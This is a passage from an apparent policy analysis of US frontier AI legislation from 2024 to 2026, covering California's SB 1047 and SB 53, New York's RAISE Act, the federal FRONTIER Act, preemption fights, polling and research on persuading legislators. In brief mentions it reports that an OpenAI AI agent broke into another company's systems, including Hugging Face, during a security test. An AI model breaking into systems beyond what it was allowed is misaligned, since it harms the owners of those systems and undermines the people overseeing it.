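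SB 1047 also required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it required owners of large computing clusters to check who was renting them. For the more serious violations, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training. Legislators softened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning some of the amendments it wanted, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

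Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom did not reject state regulation, and he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. In their June 2025 report, the experts favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification of companies' claims.

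Wiener built the second bill, SB 53, largely around those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It left out the first bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement, its checks on customers of computing clusters and its yearly audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 included audits from 2030, but legislators removed them shortly before the final vote. Developers still had to write a safety plan, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers.

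The maximum penalty also fell. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first serious violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto fit these changes poorly. If his main worry was small but dangerous models, he should have wanted a law that covered more of them. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is at least as focused on the largest companies as the bill he vetoed. The veto message is therefore a weak guide to what had to change. SB 53 differed from the vetoed bill in how much the state could make a developer do and in whether the law could keep a model off the market.

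### How New York and Illinois built on California

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still moving through the California legislature. Like SB 1047, their version banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with the sponsors for months and signed the act that December after they agreed to amend it. The amended law follows SB 53 closely. It has no release ban and caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million.

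Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, the bill follows the transparency requirements in California and New York but also requires outside audits starting in 2028.

| Provision | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
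| Safety plan | Yes, with a redacted public copy | Yes, public | Yes, public | Yes, public |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No, after amendment | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |

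The table shows that audits returned in a bill that departed less from existing law. In 2024 they were one of many new duties in a bill that had no existing law to build on. Two years later, Illinois legislators could take the rest of the package from existing laws elsewhere, leaving audits as the only new element. This history fits Lindblom's point that small steps can add up to a large change. However, none of the three laws revived the release ban.

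SB 315 was a bigger change for Illinois than for large developers that already followed California's rules. Illinois had no frontier AI law, so the bill created a new set of duties and a new job for state officials. For a large developer that already published a safety plan for California, everything except the audits was close to current practice. If companies' resistance is what usually stops these bills, then a bill's chances depend on how much it changes for developers, and a law in one large state makes the same law easier to enact in the next.

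Copying an existing law from elsewhere does not guarantee that a bill will pass. Babwah Brennen reports that a handful of states introduced frontier bills in 2026 and that only Illinois was about to enact one. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill covering published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then withdrew it. He plans to reintroduce it next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). So far, Democrats control the legislature and governor's office in every state with a frontier safety law.

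Rules for companion chatbots spread much more widely. California and New York passed the first such laws in 2025, and by July 2026 another 14 states had followed, eight of them under full Republican control. Most of the new laws build on the original two, just as the Illinois frontier law builds on earlier ones. Legislators in both parties worried about children, which probably explains the wider spread better than legal distance does.

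### Attempts to override the states

While states were copying one another, Republicans in Washington tried several times to stop them. In 2025 a group of senators led by Ted Cruz of Texas put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which would have avoided a filibuster. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Supporters then tried the defence authorisation bill, but Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company* reports that negotiators left preemption of state laws out of that bill too. Attaching a measure to a bill that Congress is bound to pass doesn't guarantee its enactment.

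A moratorium on state AI laws would take a long-established power from every state government at once, though on some measures it would be a small change, because it needs no new agency and places no requirements on AI companies. Pierson's theory predicts strong resistance to losing such a power, and Republican as well as Democratic states resisted. The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium somewhat overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted to remove it once they had lost.

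President Trump turned to measures that did not need Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't itself override state law, so its effect depends on how courts rule and how much states want the money.

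The order may have had some effect. Babwah Brennen counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date a year earlier. But states with more broadband money at stake were not clearly more cautious, and Republican and Democratic states enacted AI laws at similar rates. Many of the new laws concerned child safety and data centres, which the order had listed as exempt from preemption, though both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway.

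A president's party can agree that there should be one national rule on AI and still disagree about its content. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) describes splits among Republicans over whether platforms should be liable for harm to children, how to protect the creators of copyrighted works, and what to do about data centres.

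### The federal bill that had to be split

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would establish the testing institute in law and that tried to settle several of these disputes. It covered research funding, school curricula, teacher training, cybersecurity and safety rules for the largest models. Large developers would have to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, according to Sludge's *Staffers drafting federal AI bill took industry funded trip* (2026), and in return states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI models. The ban on state regulation would last three years unless Congress renewed it.

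*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Each could have delayed it, so the sponsors split the draft into separate bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. To illustrate the risk of a single bill with invented numbers, if each of eight committees independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving its part in time, all eight would do so only about 17 per cent of the time, even though none was particularly hostile.

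The plan worked for the less contentious parts. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan and four other cosponsors. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. These developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the duties vary with the developer's size.

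Most of this is close to what the leading companies already do or have promised, but one clause goes much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would give federal officials an explicit power to stop a model. In June, the government had to stretch export control law to do that. A bill can thus resemble existing state law in most clauses but differ sharply in one.

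Splitting the package meant that the popular bill on the testing institute could no longer help the disputed safety rules pass. Obernolte seems to have seen this drawback, because he said in September that the pieces might be recombined for a floor vote in December. The sponsors would need to settle the dispute over state law by then.

The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone.

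At the start of December 2026, the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties and remained with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan had not released the full text of the new version. If Congress does not enact the bill by 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lack of time is only part of the explanation. On 3 December, President Trump signed a large bipartisan law on energy and construction permits (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform*, 2026). The Senate had voted 73 to 25 to advance it less than a month earlier. Congress can act quickly in its last weeks when a bill's sponsors have a deal, but the permitting law followed years of negotiation, while the FRONTIER Act was four months old.

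### One objection in the Senate

The Senate had its own bill, from Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce it within a week. The talks had stalled by the morning of 29 September, hours before the signing of the White House accord. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the two sides did not yet agree and any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

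Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to do more. He declined to endorse it as a first step because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident," he said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*. His objection fits Tsebelis's point about small gains.

Warner's own AI safety bill failed more abruptly. A Republican objection had blocked it by 1 October, two days after the accord, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). Two other Warner bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate.

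A single objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. The alternative, as Volden and Wiseman explain, is to overcome a filibuster, a lengthy process that Senate leaders have time for on only a limited number of bills. Warner's setback shows that at least one senator objected, but it is poor evidence of how many would have voted for the bill. In a record of failed bills, Warner's bill would look the same as one that 90 senators opposed.

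### What the new Congress changes

When Democrats take control of both chambers in January, they will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone of New Jersey to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which holds the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She wants enforceable federal safety standards and independent audits before release, according to the National Law Review. Scott Wiener of California will also join the House as a new member.

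These changes make a federal override of state law much less likely, but they may not make a federal safety law much more likely. Even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member voted, since Democrats won at least 259 House seats. The National Law Review also notes that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. It gives the best odds to narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as children's online safety and chip exports.

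Romer and Rosenthal's setter model helps explain why preemption matters so much to the outcome. If Congress does nothing, developers will face three state frontier laws in January, and perhaps more later. Companies would therefore gain something from a federal law that replaced them all, even a fairly strict one. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues that differing rules are especially costly for small firms. Under Trahan's new version, companies would take on the federal duties and still have to meet the stricter state ones, so they have less reason to persuade Republicans to vote for it.

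Opponents of preemption reasonably reply that a federal law that froze state rules could be out of date well before it expired. Fiefia told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's version avoids that problem, but it gives up the main thing Democrats could offer for Republican votes.

Democrats can do some things without a new law. House committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than any of the state laws normally sets, but companies can ignore a request much more easily than a statute.

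Voters may change what Republicans will accept. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a local data centre may have no opinion on safety audits.

### Why did some bills pass and others fail?

There are four competing explanations. Companies may have dropped their opposition, the political climate may have changed, sponsors may have written milder bills, or the later bills may have reached friendlier governors.

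Newsom vetoed one California bill and signed the other, so a change of governor can't explain the different outcomes. In some cases, though, who holds office clearly matters. Colorado enacted a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, while Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill the following year. Colorado's legislators then cut their law back heavily in 2026, after years of delay and debate.

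The change in political climate between 2024 and 2026 doesn't match the timing of the record well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into another company's systems during a security test, and Reuters describes a sudden surge of support for federal action afterwards. Illinois legislators had already passed their audit requirement, though earlier events, such as the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model that spring, could have influenced them. Congress still had not passed a safety law by December, so a shock seems to put a bill on the agenda more reliably than it produces the votes to pass it.

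Industry support tracks success more closely. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but endorsed the Illinois bill, even though it required more than SB 53. Engine reports that OpenAI described the trend as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows. But companies probably found the later bills easier to support because the bills were milder and the companies were already complying with similar rules. If so, their support resulted partly from the drafting and the earlier laws.

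The industry does not always get the policies it wants, either. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but the governor signed it. That spring, an industry group paid for congressional staff who work on AI bills to visit technology companies in Austin. Four days after the staff returned, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft that would require audits twice a year, more often than Illinois requires.

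The evidence is strongest for milder drafting, mainly because of New York. Between June and December 2025, the governor, the legislature and the basic purpose of the RAISE Act stayed the same, but negotiators removed the release ban and cut the penalties by nine tenths before Hochul signed. California had removed the same ban a few months earlier. We can't know whether either governor would have accepted a ban, and New York's negotiators also had a finished California law to copy.

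The contrast between SB 1047 and SB 53 is better evidence about burdens than about distance from existing institutions. Both bills proposed a new statute and needed approval from the same two chambers and the same governor. SB 53 relied somewhat more on existing bodies, since it sends incident reports to the state's emergency services office. But the bills differed mainly in what developers would have to do, and above all in whether the law could stop a release. They differ mostly on the third of the five questions used earlier to measure distance.

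By contrast, some very heavy burdens on data centres did become law. Dozens of American cities have temporarily stopped data centre construction, a handful have banned it permanently, and in November voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict it. Local governments have controlled land use for a century, so they needed no new kind of authority. Maine's legislators passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

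## Who has to be persuaded, and what moves them?

SB 53 passed after Wiener removed the duties that opponents of the first bill disliked most. Advocates can also leave a proposal as it is and try to change the preferences of the people who can block it. In the voting model, this means moving the pivotal voter's ideal point. The people who can block a proposal have different powers and different reasons for refusing.

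| Actor | What it can block | How others can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| President | A federal statute, by veto, or an executive order, by not signing it | Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto |
| Committee chair | A bill in the committee's field, by never scheduling it | Party leaders can use another bill, or House members can sign a discharge petition |
| Speaker of the House | A vote of the whole House | 218 members can force a vote with the same petition |
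| 41 senators | Most bills, by refusing to end debate | Sponsors can win over some of the 41, or use a budget bill if the rules allow |
| Frontier developer | Its own part in a voluntary scheme | Congress or a state can pass a law that compels it |
| Voters | Some local projects, where ballot measures exist, but no federal bill | Courts or state legislators can sometimes overturn a local measure |

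A treaty would need foreign governments to agree as well.

A bill with many supporters can still fail to overcome one of these powers. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson had already said that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race to China (The Independent News, *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’*). A Speaker can ignore such a letter, and although a discharge petition would force a vote, it needs about twice as many signatures and normally a bill that has already spent 30 legislative days in committee.

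### The president and the call for a slowdown

Advocates of slower AI development gained well-placed allies in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

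President Trump rejected the idea of an AI slowdown within two days, telling reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*). He was milder at a technology conference the same day, saying that "we have to be a little bit careful" but that he would not stop an industry (CBN, *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). David Sacks suggested that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Fifteen days later Trump signed the White House accord, which contains only voluntary promises.

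Industry executives seem to have moved the president in May, when they wanted less oversight and he called off the signing of his AI order. They failed in September, when several of them wanted slower development, so he does not simply do what the industry asks. He probably already wanted rapid development, because he sees AI as vital to competition with China and to the stock market, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes.

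The June order is the best sign that he can change his position, because it followed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, a specific threat with an obvious link to national security. But he called the danger a hoax only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, so a specific threat is evidently not always enough to persuade him.

In his March framework, Trump also asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the AP that Democrats might benefit from aligning their proposals with that list, though they might then struggle to convince voters that a bill addressed all their concerns. If a safety provision were part of such a bill, Trump would have a reason to sign it, which matters because overriding a veto would take many Republican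 votes.

### Committee leaders and the dispute over an AI panel

Some of the resistance to new AI institutions comes from legislators who want to regulate AI. Committee chairs control which bills advance and usually have the power to issue subpoenas, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A new panel on AI could take some of that power away from existing chairs.

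In February 2025, Jay Obernolte was pressing for a House select committee, a special committee for one subject. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they felt he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away", which he denied. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders of both parties for a bipartisan select committee (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

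In November the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper put the same proposal to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. He wrote that the panel could complement existing committees (Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked for outside evaluation of models and for the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers and promised to strengthen existing committees' oversight role.

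Members of Congress who led existing committees, or were in line to, were less enthusiastic about a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, in line to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, in line for the health and labour committee, did not endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the departing Commerce chairman, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a House panel to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer beat Van Hollen on 1 December without saying whether he supported the idea, and Congress had made no decision by 4 December.

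Two weaker bodies had much less trouble. In December 2025 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a party commission on AI. He made Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the science and energy committees, ex officio co-chairs (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, 2025). This gave the committee leaders with the most jurisdiction to lose seats from the start. In November 2026 members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can advise colleagues and help write bills but has no formal power over them.

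One would expect this pattern if a new body is easy to create when it leaves everyone else's powers alone. The easiest panel to create would therefore help least with a bill like the Great American AI Act, which faced as many as eight committees. A select committee could speed up such a bill only if those committees gave up their jurisdiction over it. Otherwise, it might just add another committee to the process.

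Cruz's objection is not only self-interest, since permanent committees have staff who know the laws that an AI bill would amend. The Senate has also tried working outside its committees, and little legislation resulted. In 2023 Schumer organised nine closed forums where senators heard from technology executives and others. The forums led to a report that emphasised funding, but access to experts did not produce enough votes for bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data, which failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the forums' secrecy, which left the public with little understanding of the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

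Advocates are now trying to influence who becomes a chair as well as what the chairs think. More than 50 groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to give the posts only to members who favour binding rules, oppose preempting stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). House Democrats choose chairs partly by length of service, which limits what such a campaign can achieve.

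### Experiments on legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on persuading legislators about AI. In late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information with fact sheets, and the controls only described the think tank. Each type had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

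The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control message and stories raised it by 34 per cent, a difference too small to show that either approach was better. Ethical and economic versions also did equally well, regardless of party (Schiff and Schiff, 2024).

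These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 100 of every 1,000 offices in the control group had engaged, 128 would have after receiving expert information and 134 after receiving a story. Most offices would still have ignored every version. Engagement also doesn't mean a legislator will vote for a bill, since an aide can click on a link for a legislator who has already decided to oppose it.

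Offices engaged more in professional legislatures, which have more staff and longer sessions, and in states with less experience of AI policy. The second finding suggests that outreach works best before legislators know the subject. Most legislators had heard a great deal about AI by 2026, so the same emails might well have a smaller effect now.

A larger outreach programme during the COVID-19 pandemic has the same limitation. Researchers sent short, plain briefs to 3,034 state legislators on health committees and compared them with 1,016 others. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, legislators who were sent the briefs published 24 per cent more social media posts using the language of COVID-19 research. The programme changed what legislators talked about, but posts are no better than clicks as evidence of how they would vote.

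Daniel Bergan reports in *Contacting your legislator?* that emails from constituents urging New Hampshire legislators to support smoke-free workplace bills raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points. An effect of that size would decide many close votes. But those messages came from constituents, who can vote a legislator out, and they concerned a familiar policy in a small state. A United States senator deciding on a frontier AI bill also hears from party leaders, donors and company lobbyists, so one more batch of emails would probably matter less.

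*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. So a story that gets a legislator to open an email may also make them less likely to support the policy in it.

After the 2021 emails, the same researchers invited 7,355 legislators to answer questions about AI. Only 129 offices responded, about 2 per cent, so the answers are weak evidence about legislators in general. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines these answers with case studies of four AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills won votes from both parties partly because neither party was yet associated with the issue, and sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy area divided legislators least. Sponsors could also call on academics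 whom both parties trusted.

These opportunities narrowed as lobbyists organised and AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties. Legislators who had agreed on mild early measures then fought over stronger ones. So a unanimous vote for a task force or a testing institute is a poor guide to how the same legislators would vote on a licensing requirement. But the case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how often the same tactics failed.

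### What companies offer, and where advocates disagree

Legislators and presidents often treat an AI developer's objection to a bill as a reason to stop, even though no developer can veto a statute. In June 2026 the two leading American developers each published a proposal for the federal law it said it wanted. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through OpenAI's proposal clause by clause. OpenAI's proposal would turn the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law, preempt state laws on the same risks, and require annual outside audits. The federal testing institute would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not stop a release, and the company could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline.

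Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a sentient tree who takes a full day to say hello.

The bill that Anthropic then circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, appears weaker than this. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that it would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would give the commerce secretary the power to block models. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state law was not precise enough and promised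 to rewrite it.

Companies and safety advocates overlap most on disclosure and outside audits. OpenAI's blueprint includes both, six companies promised audits in the White House accord, and Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both want independent evaluation. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could set up fastest, because companies already publish safety frameworks and legislators could copy the reporting formats in SB 53 and the European code. This is good evidence that policies closer to current practice are easier to enact.

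The agreement on audits is narrower than it looks. Under OpenAI's proposal, an auditor would check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, and the company could redact its public reports to protect trade secrets. An advocate who wants auditors to judge whether the framework itself is good enough is asking for a different law.

The two deeper disagreements are over who, if anyone, can stop a release and whether federal law should preempt state law. OpenAI wants preemption, while the 50 advocacy groups want chairs who will refuse it. Khan warns that Congress could easily enact preemption first, because it needs no new testing methods, and leave a gap in which the state laws are gone and the federal system does not yet work. Preemption would then be both the quickest part of the package to enact and the part the industry most wants.

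Some advocates reject the whole approach. In early December a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. It remains unclear how much government supervision Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk would accept. Their September statements might seem to bring companies closer to Irreplaceable's position, but the four did not agree on a bill. They could sincerely want a rule for everyone while still racing, because a company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to rivals.

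Companies' spending may be a better guide to their positions than their essays. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The PAC spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. Bores accused OpenAI of claiming to have supported bills it had lobbied against. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but a legislator considering a similar law would notice that spending.

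### Popular rules and other priorities

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Most questions made people choose between two policies:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
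| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 13% |

The ban in these questions was temporary, lasting until research proved the systems safe. It won easily against no regulation but lost heavily to mandatory standards. As in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, support depends on the fallback, so a moratorium campaign can truthfully claim a majority only when the alternative is no regulation.

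The institute tested this more directly with data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose a ban. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with safety rules and job protections.

Across eight differently worded questions, support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. Some of that range reflects differences between the policies, which included national security testing and mandatory standards. Wording probably also raised the highest figure, because that question described the standards as preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, aims few people would oppose. An even larger majority, 86 per cent, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but that question only asked whether people agreed and mentioned no drawbacks.

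Respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated 4.2-point margin of error is less reliable than it would be for a random sample. But no plausible sampling error would reverse a 78 to 8 result.

The poll shows more support for a federal compromise on state laws than the institute suggests. Only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, which the institute calls its weakest proposal. But 50 per cent would let states act only until Congress passes federal rules, and 20 per cent would let them set their own rules indefinitely. The 50 per cent could accept Obernolte and Trahan's original bargain on state law.

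Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on most safety questions but differed much more on whether AI affected their vote in November. In an NBC exit poll, 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The issue ranked last of five, far behind corruption at 90 per cent and the cost of living at 89 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026). Only 23 per cent of all voters called it crucial. A Republican senator could reasonably conclude that most Republican voters like safety standards but few would punish a senator for voting against them.

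The figures for data centres alone support the same conclusion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby, but that Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates.

Some politicians changed their position under pressure. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced a halt to new data centre permits as opposition grew. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that Abbott lost anyway, as did Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, who had also switched. In Utah, the president of the state senate lost a primary in June after championing a huge AI campus. Voters could see these projects and connect them to their water and electricity bills. An audit requirement for frontier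 models isn't visible locally in this way, so a legislator has less to fear from opposing one.

### Does public support predict enactment?

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected survey questions about proposed changes in American policy and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. Gilens and Benjamin Page analysed 1,779 of these questions, from 1981 to 2002, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). When about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time.

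Support among affluent Americans predicted a policy's adoption better than support among average citizens did. A change had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about a 45 per cent chance when four in five did. After Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of organised interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect.

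Other researchers dispute how much this reveals about who has power. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals in the same data. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. The finding that popular changes often fail holds either way.

Mandatory AI standards have 78 per cent support, close to the level at which Gilens and Page found that 43 per cent of proposals were adopted. Congress has enacted only 2.5 per cent of AI bills since 2015, but that rate isn't directly comparable because it counts bills rather than proposals in polls, and pollsters tend to ask about proposals that are already prominent. The 43 per cent rate also averages proposals the president opposed with those he didn't, so it may overstate the standards' chances while Trump can veto them.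 Gilens counted a proposal as successful if it was adopted within four years, so the standards that voters chose in the institute's poll would qualify if the government adopted them by June 2030.

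## What do expert panels and simulations predict?

Gilens and Page's rate of 43 per cent is an average over proposals of every kind, so it can't show whether Congress is more likely to require safety audits than training licences. To get more specific forecasts, some researchers have asked panels of experts to judge AI policies one by one, and others have built simulations in which language models play the politicians, companies and voters.

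### American experts in early 2025

Most of the panels used some version of the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire without knowing who else is taking part, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used the method with 24 American experts on AI technology and policy. The researchers, from the American policy research organisation RAND, ran three rounds in January and February 2025 and published the results in March 2026. The questions covered 11 categories of measure that might lead developers to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a loss of human control.

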